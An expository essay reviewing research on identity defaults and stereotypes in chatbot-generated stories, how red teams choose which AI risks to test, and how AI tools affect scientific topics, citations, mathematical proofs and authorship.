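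The EU has gone further, but mostly by giving vetted researchers a right to request records from the company, whereas Sandvig and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to run their own experiments. The Commission's objection to X's ban on scraping is closer to what they wanted. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency resembles their observatory, but it belongs to the Commission and helps enforce the Act, and they seem to have wanted an independent body.

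Article 40 would not have helped much with the audits in the lawsuit. It covers risks in the EU, and Sandvig and Karahalios wanted to study discrimination on property websites in the United States. Mislove and Wilson named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as sites they might test, but only LinkedIn is large enough in Europe to fall under the Article. To study how the other three rank candidates, researchers still have to make false accounts and risk being sued.

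## The stories chatbots tell when identity is left open

A property site selects from existing homes, and an auditor can count which ones it shows to whom. A chatbot writes something new each time and has to fill in details the user never mentioned. A user may ask for a love story, for example, without specifying who the lovers are. In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (2024), Gillespie examined how the chatbots of 2023 filled in such details.

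Gillespie starts from an observation in linguistics that people say "gay wedding" but rarely "straight wedding", because listeners take "wedding" alone to mean a straight one. Linguists call the version people assume when nothing is specified an unmarked category. Gillespie cites an earlier example from Safiya Noble, who found that a Google search for "professional hairstyles" returned only pictures of white people. Users had to add the word "Black" to see Black people. These assumptions came naturally to many speakers long before chatbots existed, and Gillespie wanted to know how often chatbots would reproduce them.

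### Five prompts, fifty times each

He wrote five prompts, each asking for three paragraphs:

- a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after
- a story about a couple who want to marry and argue with their disapproving parents at a family gathering on "a significant holiday"
- a story about someone who faces discrimination at work, then goes home and cooks a favourite meal
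- a news report about a disagreement between a white man and a Black man, in which the police try to break up the fight
- a sketch of Riley, who was bullied in high school and then found someone who could help

Between 29 March and 14 April 2023, he gave each prompt 50 times to ChatGPT, to Google's Bard, and to two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI, "balanced" and "creative". The tools refused 46 of the 1,000 requests, 41 of them for the police report. He and his research assistants read and coded the other 954 responses.

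The repetition matters because a chatbot picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt produces different stories. Suppose a tool writes about a queer couple 5 per cent of the time. A tester who asks once will probably get a straight couple and learn almost nothing. The chance of getting no queer couples is still about 60 per cent with ten requests, but falls to about 8 per cent with 50. Gillespie complains that journalists and researchers often reported a single response as what "AI says".

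### What the stories assumed

Of the 198 love stories, one was clearly about a queer couple. Another 177 gave one lover masculine pronouns and the other feminine ones. The remaining 20 left a pronoun out but otherwise read like the rest, such as the one about Alex, a software engineer, and Lena, a graphic designer. Gillespie coded these as "presumably straight" and kept them separate, since counting Alex as a man would have repeated the assumption he was testing. One of the 200 marriage stories was also about a queer couple, and it was the only one in which the parents objected to the couple's sexuality. Bard wrote both queer stories.

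The marriage stories named a holiday 154 times. Thanksgiving accounted for 139 of these mentions, Christmas for 12, the Fourth of July for two and Easter for one, although people all over the world could use these tools.

In the discrimination stories, 195 of the 200 main characters were women. The usual reasons for the discrimination were gender (133 stories) and race (81), sometimes together. Age and religion came up three times each, and disability, pregnancy and caste never did. In the dinner stories, the tools varied the meal far more than the cook. Of the 197 meals, 23 were vegetarian, and every tool produced at least one, though Gillespie had expected them to overlook vegetarian food. This shows that the tools could vary a detail nobody had specified.

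Jobs also varied, within limits. In the love stories, 41 men and 7 women were software engineers, while 50 women and 7 men were graphic designers. All but 7 of the 376 jobs were white-collar.

The police report was the only prompt that stated anyone's race. In most of the 159 responses, both men were equally at fault. In 22 of the 23 responses where only one man was at fault, it was the white man. The police behaved reasonably in 123 responses and unreasonably in three. Gillespie interprets this as a normative view of the police as benevolent and effective. He may be right, but his prompt had already given the police the job of breaking up a fight, so the wording probably explains part of the result.

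Riley's pronouns depended on the tool. Bard usually picked "he" or "she", while ChatGPT and Bing's balanced mode mostly wrote "they". Bing's creative mode avoided pronouns to the point of writing, twice, that Riley locked "Rileyself" in the bathroom. Gillespie thinks this almost certainly results from the companies' efforts to handle gender carefully. Yet none of the stories attributed the bullying to Riley's gender identity, race, class or disability. Five mentioned sexuality, and two of those had borrowed from news reports about a real person.

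Gillespie used his own signed-in account, so he could not rule out that the tools had adjusted their answers to his location or history. He also did not imitate the way people really use chatbots, which may involve several rounds of revision. He therefore calls the study "an algorithmic poke" rather than a full audit, and does not offer the counts as precise rates. The results describe versions of the tools that are now long out of date (ChatGPT was then running GPT-3.5).

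### A skew that one user cannot see

The counts show that the stories were skewed, but not that anyone took the skew for granted. Gillespie gives a reason to expect that people would. Anyone can count the queer couples in the books on a bookshop's shelves, whereas each chatbot user sees only their own stories. If one love story in 200 has a queer couple, a user who asks for ten stories has a 95 per cent chance of seeing none. That user can't tell this tool from one that writes queer couples ten times as often, because ten stories without a queer couple would be quite likely from either.

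He also imagines the one user in 200 who gets the queer story. That person might welcome it, or dismiss it as a mistake or as Silicon Valley's politics. They might also object that they hadn't asked for it, though the other 199 users didn't ask for a straight couple either.

This account of how a default could escape notice is convincing, but Gillespie did not study any users. A researcher could test it much as the Facebook feed study did, by showing people 50 answers to their own prompt side by side and asking what surprised them. Without such a test, the studies of newer models are also evidence about skew, and only indirectly about naturalisation.

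### Animals, chief executives and 23 models

The closest successor to Gillespie's study uses stories about talking animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) expected that developers had trained their models to be careful about gender when writing about doctors and flight attendants, but not about bears. They asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, which required the models to refer to the animal. They varied the animal, the place and the model's settings, and ran every combination 50 times, producing 23,800 stories. The animal was male in 40.6 per cent of the stories and female in 2.2 per cent. The rest used "it" or repeated the animal's name.

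Walsh had earlier worked on a survey that gave 1,327 people almost the same opening. In the survey, the animal always went to a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories.

| How the story referred to the animal | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| Masculine | 39.8% | 31.6% |
| Neutral, or by name only | 46.7% | 65.6% |

The models wrote about a fifth fewer male animals than people did, and four-fifths fewer female ones. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers had encouraged neutral language to reduce bias. If so, this removed most of the females but few of the males. The people in the comparison were readers of a data journalism site, who may not write like everyone else. Still, no model in the study put female animals in more than 3.8 per cent of its stories.

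The skew can go the other way with human characters. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six recent models 30 times to invent a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women, compared with about 33 per cent of real American chief executives.

Their larger test covered six roles in 12 countries. Some prompts required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but let it choose them. Zheng and colleagues compared the last three with each country's population, using a score that is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for no overlap. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.61. By the study's population figures, a model that always picked a country's largest group would score about 0.35 at most, so these models must often have picked another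 group. When the prompts didn't require these details, too few stories mentioned religion, race or orientation for a comparison of all six models. This suggests that in an ordinary story the models often leave such things out by default, and readers may fill the gap with whatever identity they take for granted.

Users who switch to another chatbot may find similar patterns. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in 10 languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as being non-binary, and the researchers recorded the character's other traits. They kept a pairing only if the second trait was at least twice as common among characters with the first trait as among all characters. For example, if 10 per cent of all characters worked in the arts, at least 20 per cent of non-binary characters would have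 to do so for the pairing to be kept.

A panel of 247 people in Britain then judged which of the 1,580 pairings reinforced harmful stereotypes. Every model produced some that did. A quarter of the harmful pairings appeared in at least half the models, while the rest were less widely shared. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest shared training data as the likely cause of the overlap.

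The language of the prompt also mattered. About half of the harmful pairings a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. When prompted in English, for instance, models linked Latin American immigrants with little education. Gillespie wondered whether Thanksgiving had appeared in the responses he got because he wrote his prompts in English, and this finding makes that more plausible.

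### Do the defaults just follow the odds?

Most couples are straight, which explains why nearly all the couples in the chatbots' stories were straight, but not why the chatbots made that majority even larger. The population figures that Zheng and colleagues use put gay and lesbian people at about 2 per cent of American adults, and bisexual people at about 3 per cent. If 2 per cent of fictional couples were of the same sex, Gillespie's 398 love and marriage stories would include about eight such couples. They included two, and chance would produce a shortfall that large less than 2 per cent of the time.

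Real-world proportions explain the results less well for discrimination. Gillespie cites a survey in which 23 per cent of American women and 10 per cent of men reported gender discrimination at work. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, women would then make up about 70 per cent of the people affected, but they were 97.5 per cent of the main characters in the chatbots' stories. Real-world proportions don't explain the stories about chief executives, since the models reversed the real majority. Talking animals have no real-world sex ratio, so the natural comparison for those stories is with what people write, and the models wrote about far fewer females than people do.

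A better reply is that a chatbot should guess what each user wants. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who ask for a love story would like a straight couple and five would like a queer one. A chatbot that always writes straight couples would please 95 of them. One that writes queer couples at random 5 per cent of the time would please only about 90, because most of its queer stories would go to people who wanted straight ones. A company that wants to please each user therefore has a reason to give everyone what the majority wants. That decision is sensible for each individual user, but it means queer couples appear only in the stories of people who ask for them.

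The strength of this defence depends on what users want, which none of these studies measured. Many people who ask for a love story may not care. A wrong guess also does little damage, since the user can ask again.

Gillespie considers the related objection that anyone who wants a queer love story can request one. He found that a prompt for two men in love produced them every time, but he thinks this solves only half the problem. Queer readers can see themselves in the stories they request, while people who would never make the request get stories without such couples. His argument depends on a view of what fiction should do for the public, which someone who thinks of a chatbot as a private tool can reasonably reject. It is more persuasive if writers publish what chatbots draft, because readers then get the default without having written the prompt.

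No number would settle how often each identity should appear. For American chief executives, Zheng and colleagues list three standards: 33 per cent women, to match the current workforce; 49.8 per cent, to match the population; and 50 per cent, to treat the categories equally. They prefer to match the population, arguing that the workforce reflects unequal schooling, promotion and hiring, so a story should copy it only for a stated reason, such as simulating a workplace. A model that makes every chief executive a woman is skewed by all three standards. Gillespie also thinks there is no correct share of queer love stories, and he objects mainly to a handful of companies choosing that share for everybody.

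### How a default gets into a chatbot

The first source is the training text. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so it learns that love stories usually have a man and a woman in them. People also decide what to leave out of that text. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the filters on one widely used collection disproportionately removed documents that discussed LGBTQ identities or used African American English.

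A setting called temperature controls how often the software chooses something other than the most likely next word. If one word is nine times as likely as another at the normal setting, halving the temperature makes it 81 times as likely, and doubling the temperature makes it only three times as likely. A developer who lowers the temperature to get more predictable prose therefore also makes rare characters rarer. But Finkley and colleagues moved the setting up or down by as much as a quarter and saw little change in the animals' pronouns, so adjusting it is unlikely to remove a strong default.

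Next, companies pay people to rate the model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Suppose raters prefer the more familiar of two stories 55 per cent of the time. If training pushes the model towards whichever kind usually wins, the model can end up telling the familiar kind far more than 55 per cent of the time. In *Autocompleting inequality* (2025), Zajko argues from the companies' own documents that this stage reproduces some social hierarchies and reshapes or flattens others, and that commercial aims are the main influence on it.

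Companies also write instructions for their models and run filters that block certain requests or answers. The awkward avoidance of pronouns for Riley seems to come from such rules or from the ratings, since people seldom write that way.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which source produced a particular default. Finkley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o made 40 per cent of its animals male and the later GPT-5.1 made 65 per cent male. They think a difference in training after the first stage is likely, but the two models may also have learned from different text. Gillespie declined to guess which causes mattered most in 2023.

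### Asking for variety

A company could add a hidden instruction to vary the characters. Google tried this with images, and Zajko cites the outcry in 2024 when the results included historically inaccurate pictures. A model may also produce more kinds of people but give each kind a narrow set of traits, which is harder to spot than a historical error.

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT four prompts about a non-binary character, ten times each. ChatGPT named the character Alex, Taylor, Jordan or Jamie in 33 of the 40 responses. The characters often wanted to campaign for inclusion or express their true identity. These are fine ambitions, but people may also want things unrelated to their identity, such as a promotion.

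Le Jeune and colleagues found that instructions forbidding stereotypes reduced harmful pairings, but instructions asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. This makes sense because a request for diversity concerns who appears in a story, while the stereotypes are in what the story says about them.

In a workshop study by Taylor and colleagues, 13 queer artists in the United States used GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks and discussed the results in weekly meetings. One artist requested 24 images of "intimacy" without specifying anyone's identity, and none showed a same-sex couple. When artists did mention queerness, they got clichés. Those who asked for "a queer person" got people who were mostly young, thin and masculine, with a great many rainbows. When another artist asked GPT-4 for queer poetry, the first attempt was about "hidden love", and she had to ask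 for a version without shame.

DALL-E 3's filters also rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 requests. Words associated with rejection included "erotic", "police" and "female", while "officer" and "male" were associated with acceptance. This is weaker evidence than an audit would give, because the artists chose the words and often repeated a request. One artist asked who had decided what was "safe for work", and why a queer perspective was not. Several artists nonetheless found GPT-4 helpful for cover letters and other office writing, where conventional prose is an advantage.

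The artists did not see these norms as natural, and many had set out to find them. As Bowker and Star would expect, people whom a default leaves out are better placed to notice it. The study provides little information about users who are comfortable with the default.

The study also offers slight evidence that chatbots change what people write. Two of the artists each used GPT-4 to edit a letter to an artist whose work had been used to train the models, and both said it made the letter more positive. One had meant hers to be rather cold. However, the edits are evidence about the software's style, and neither artist reported a change of opinion. The study also had no comparison group of people who had not used a chatbot.

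### Who looks for harm before release

One way companies test models before releasing them is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the model produce something it shouldn't. The American military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own people played the enemy. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) ask who decides what a model shouldn't produce.

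AI companies mostly decide which risks to test their models for. OpenAI described starting from "an initial hypothesis" about which areas were riskiest, then adjusting it. For GPT-4, it consulted more than 50 outside experts, mainly in cybersecurity and policing online platforms. For an early project, Anthropic hired several hundred untrained online workers and told them to make the AI "behave badly". In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tested models at a hacking conference, but such events depend on the companies' cooperation, and the companies decide what to do with the findings.

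Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with the early days of social media, when platforms had their own employees judge harmful posts. One rule of thumb was "Feel bad? Take it down". Those employees underestimated the harms that women, ethnic minorities and queer people faced, because few had faced such harms themselves. The comparison is sensible, but it is an argument from history, and the essay does not measure what any red team has missed. Gillespie and colleagues also worry about the testers. Someone who spends the day thinking like a harasser may suffer for it, and a confidentiality agreement can prevent them from talking about it.

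A more varied red team would probably recognise more kinds of offensive answer. It could still miss the defaults described here, because red-teamers look for bad answers and a love story about a man and a woman is not one. Zheng and colleagues likewise point out that none of their invented executives is an error. The skew appears only when someone gives a model the same harmless request dozens of times and counts the results. That person can call the skew a fault only if they can defend a view of what the count should have been.

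## AI in scientific research: topics, citations and authorship

A scientist who asks a chatbot for ten papers on a subject may get ten good ones but, like someone who asks it for a love story, cannot see what it might have offered instead. Scientists used software to choose their reading long before chatbots existed, and they now also use AI to analyse data and prove theorems. Each of these uses can affect what they study and what they accept as knowledge.

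### From browsing to searching

Before journals went online, researchers often had to look for an article in a bound volume, turning past articles on other subjects. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied how citations changed when this became unnecessary. He combined the citations in 34 million articles with records of when journal issues became available online. As more issues came online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals.

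Evans argues that easier access narrowed citation because a search returns only what matches the query, and links lead quickly to whatever other authors already cite. Printed indexes were poor, so readers came across work they had not been looking for. In a passage quoted in *Impact of Online Journals on Citation Rates* (2008), he suggests that this browsing "may have facilitated broader comparisons" and led researchers to older work. Neither online search nor the library shelves were designed to have these effects.

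The explanation is plausible, but citations do not show how an author found an article. *Electronic Journals and Changes in Scholarly Article Seeking and Reading Patterns* (2008) notes that the effect was stronger for journals that were free online, so cost probably did not keep researchers from the other articles. Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault disputed the trend itself in 2009, replying that citations had been spreading over more papers. Both findings could be right if going online narrowed citation while something else, such as longer reference lists, widened it by more.

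Language models may add to the concentration. Andres Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, had GPT-4o suggest references for 10,000 papers and compared its roughly 275,000 suggestions with the papers' actual references. The model favoured papers that were already highly cited, as well as recent papers and those with short titles or few authors. Its suggestions were about as relevant to each paper's subject as the real references, so an author checking them one at a time would find little to object to, because the skew appears only across the full set.

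GPT-4o suggested references based on what it had learned in training, and some of them did not exist. Newer research tools search databases before they answer, so they may favor different references. But a tool that sorts its results by number of citations would also favor highly cited work, and its makers would have chosen that deliberately.

### Forty-one million papers

Evans also co-wrote the largest study of how AI affects what scientists work on, which appeared online in 2024 and in *Nature* in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods.

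Nobody could read that many papers, so the researchers trained a language model to recognise the ones that used AI. The positive examples were papers from eight AI journals and conferences, and the negative ones were a random selection of other papers. The researchers used the model to find more journals and conferences devoted to AI, then trained it again on the larger set. One version used titles and another used abstracts, and the researchers averaged the two results. The software identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

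Twelve experts then judged 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one. They agreed almost perfectly, and the software had an F1-score of 0.875 when measured against their judgements. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the software found.

That is a good score, but it may overstate the software's accuracy. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten that used AI, too few for a useful test, so the experts' sample presumably contained a much higher proportion. In the full collection, papers without AI outnumber the others by more than 130 to one. If the software wrongly flagged even one in 500 of the papers without AI, those errors would amount to about 82,000 papers, more than a quarter of all those it identified. The software also misses any use of AI that the title and abstract do not mention.

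### Better careers for some scientists

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it went on to lead a research project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for the rest. Hao and colleagues treated the last author listed on a paper as the project's leader, the usual convention in these fields. Teams that used AI also included fewer junior scientists, about two on average instead of three. The average gain may therefore not reflect the loss to people who never got a place on a team.

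These differences would partly exist even if AI were useless. In the career analysis, Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published at least one AI paper as an AI user, and a person who publishes a lot has more chances to do that. Suppose half of all scientists write 3 papers and half write 30, each paper has a 1 per cent chance of using AI, and using AI has no effect. About 3 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second will count as AI users. The AI users will have written 27 papers on average and everyone else 15.

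The researchers compared scientists whose early careers were similar and found that the advantages remained, so they conclude that AI itself contributed. The comparison helps, but two people who start out alike can still diverge for other reasons. One may join a rich laboratory with powerful computers, capable colleagues and a famous director, any of which could lead to more citations. Later in the paper, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause, which is the safer conclusion.

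### Did science become narrower?

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects. They then measured the "diameter" of the space that batches of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines, and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

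Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, previous impact and funding were almost unrelated to how much AI research it attracted, but the supply of data did matter. A technical method can therefore influence what people study, because a scientist whose tool needs a million examples will look for a question that has them. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have few data, and the researchers worry that scientists will neglect them.

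Hao and colleagues also examined papers that cite the same earlier work. These papers sometimes cite one another too, which suggests that their authors are building on each other's results. This happened 22 per cent less often when the earlier work used AI, and they describe the resulting groups of papers as "lonely crowds". However, papers citing an AI paper covered slightly more ground than those citing a paper that did not use AI, so AI papers do not seem to lead to narrower individual papers.

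The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" goes further than this evidence. The 4.63 per cent is a difference between AI papers and other papers in the same fields, not between science before and after AI. Adding AI papers cannot by itself narrow the range of topics that science covers, however closely those papers cluster. The range would shrink only if scientists gave up other topics in order to use AI, and the comparison does not show whether they did.

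Another difficulty with the measurement is that Hao and colleagues selected the AI papers by terms such as "neural network" in their titles and abstracts, which the mapping software also uses. Papers that share a method will share some vocabulary, and may therefore look closer together. It would help to know whether papers that use another popular technique, such as gene editing, are equally clustered. If they are, the narrowing is a feature of popular methods in general, of which AI is the latest.

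A study of a single tool offers a better test of cause. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, suddenly gave biologists predicted structures for a great many proteins whose structures were unknown. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared research on those proteins with research on proteins whose structures biologists already knew. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second, so scientists moved towards less-studied proteins. They have so far found no such shift in early drug development.

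The two studies are more consistent than they seem. If AI research concentrates on topics that already have data, a tool that supplies data about neglected proteins should draw researchers to them. AI may then narrow or widen a field depending on whether it relies on existing data or produces new data. Hao and colleagues suggest something similar when they call for AI systems that help scientists make new observations.

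### Illusions of understanding

A narrower range of topics would matter less if scientists knew about it and could correct it. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2024) argue that scientists may not know about it. They sort scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle reads and summarises the literature. A Surrogate supplies substitutes for data that are hard to collect, for example by answering a questionnaire in place of human volunteers. A Quant analyses more data than people can handle, and an Arbiter reviews scientists' work.

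All four promise to overcome human limits of time, attention and impartiality, which is why scientists are inclined to trust them. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective or their workload was high. Research often meets both conditions. They think this trust can produce three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth:** scientists believe they understand something better than they do, perhaps because a model predicts it accurately.
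- **Exploratory breadth:** they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- **Objectivity:** they believe a tool has no point of view, or includes all of them, when it carries those of its developers and training data.

The illusion of breadth closely resembles naturalisation. Suppose psychologists study loneliness with simulated volunteers. They can test any hypothesis that can be tested with a questionnaire, but not one that requires watching people at a party. If every laboratory adopts the method, no one's results will show what is missing, and loneliness may come to mean whatever the questionnaire measures. Messeri and Crockett call this a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. They do not oppose using AI in science, but they argue that better models would not remove the danger, because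 people would trust them more.

The argument is careful and gives reasons to expect these illusions, but it does not measure how common they are. Hao and colleagues do not measure this either, because they counted papers and did not ask scientists what they thought they were exploring. A fairly simple test could have scientists rate how well they understand a result, then explain it step by step, to see whether those who had used AI overrated their understanding by more.

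One reply is that scientists have always relied on things they do not fully understand. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes this point about mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), though he is not answering Messeri and Crockett. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI produces, and he sees nothing necessarily wrong with that.

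Messeri and Crockett could accept most of this, because they also say that individuals depend on what other people know. The remaining question is whether anyone understands each part. Somebody understood every page of the classification when writing it, but possibly nobody understands an AI-written proof until a person studies it.

### What a solved problem used to prove

By autumn 2026 this question was urgent in mathematics, because AI was solving famous problems faster than people could study the solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column, describes a case from late November. Anthropic and OpenAI announced, within hours of each other, proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two classes of problem, VP and VNP. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row,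 they are:

- determinant: *ad* − *bc*
- permanent: *ad* + *bc*

A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The new proofs establish that, in Valiant's model of computation, there is no comparably quick way to find the permanent. A program called Lean checked every step, so the result is certain. People will learn why changing some minus signs to plus signs makes the problem so much harder only if somebody works through the proofs and explains them.

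In September, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies treating this as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of a new idea, because people usually couldn't solve one without it. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook. If a machine can solve the problem without a new idea, or moves on to the next problem before anyone has extracted the idea, the solution is weaker evidence that anybody has learned something. Google's count of links became less reliable in a similar way once people made links with Google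 in mind.

The medallists also say that supervisors choose problems partly to train students, and that ideas survive because people pass them on. A month earlier, Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, wrote more generally in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are its "residue".

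This undervalues theorems a little. An engineer or cryptographer who relies on a theorem mainly needs it to be true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a June 2026 statement endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, says that proofs provide certainty as well as understanding. A proof checked by Lean provides certainty at once, even if understanding takes years.

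András Juhász of the University of Oxford makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and says that recent statements often confuse this fear with the purpose of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks research should aim to enlarge public knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discovery.

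The medallists do not want people to take for granted that a solved problem is progress. AI companies have a commercial reason to encourage that belief, because solved problems are easy to count and advertise. Juhász and Nguyen are wary of a different assumption, that mathematics must go on as it did when only humans could do it. These positions are compatible, and nearly everyone quoted here says that understanding matters most. They disagree about how much understanding will survive if problems are solved quickly, and nobody has measured that yet.

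A paper is also becoming a poor proxy for ability in hiring. It used to be fairly good evidence that a young mathematician could do mathematics, but Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no help. They recommend that departments rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, and they want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on having proved something first.

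### Who signs the proof

That culture makes authorship important, but there is no agreement on how to assign it when an AI finds a proof. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, OpenAI signs papers as a company, and the Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans.

OpenAI had already signed this way in May, when its model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, says the blog had named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". The post supports his view of this paper, but adds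 that most publishers do not allow an AI tool as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

Responsibility is also central to the Leiden Declaration, which says that specific authors take credit for a result and answer for its correctness. Even when a computer has checked every step of a proof, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement it checked means what the paper's title says. The declaration points out that errors can enter when a claim is translated into a formal statement. An author also has to say whose earlier ideas the proof used. According to the declaration, AI models frequently fail to cite the human work they draw on, though it gives no figures.

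Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI that produces a valid proof should sometimes get the credit. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a newsletter post by a supporter of the declaration, concedes that its rule is a political statement and does not follow from the concept of an author. That concession is sensible, because large physics experiments list thousands of authors under rules their members agreed on, and many of those authors wrote none of the text. Elsewhere, the newsletter says that people in the technology industry often imagine a mathematics without mathematicians, and that this vision is political too.

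Here again, both sides want to keep people from adopting a convention without noticing. Supporters of the Leiden rule do not want whatever generates a proof to count as its author by default, while those who would credit an AI object to reserving the word "author" for humans merely because it has always meant that. Showing that Claude made a difference to a proof does not settle which side is right.

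Much of the difficulty comes from using one line of names to give several kinds of information. From "Claude", readers can learn how the proof came about, but not whom to write to if the references are wrong. "OpenAI" identifies somebody who can be held responsible, but not what the people and the model each did. With a human author's name, readers have someone to question, but may not learn that the human contributed only a prompt. Papers could give these facts separately, and many have begun to. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent of the August papers credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

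By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some use of AI, according to Quanta. The figures depend on what authors choose to disclose, so part of the rise may come from authors being more open. Readers may still assume that a paper was written entirely by humans if it does not mention AI. If AI becomes as ordinary in mathematics as a search engine, authors may stop mentioning it, and the few who work without it will have to say so.
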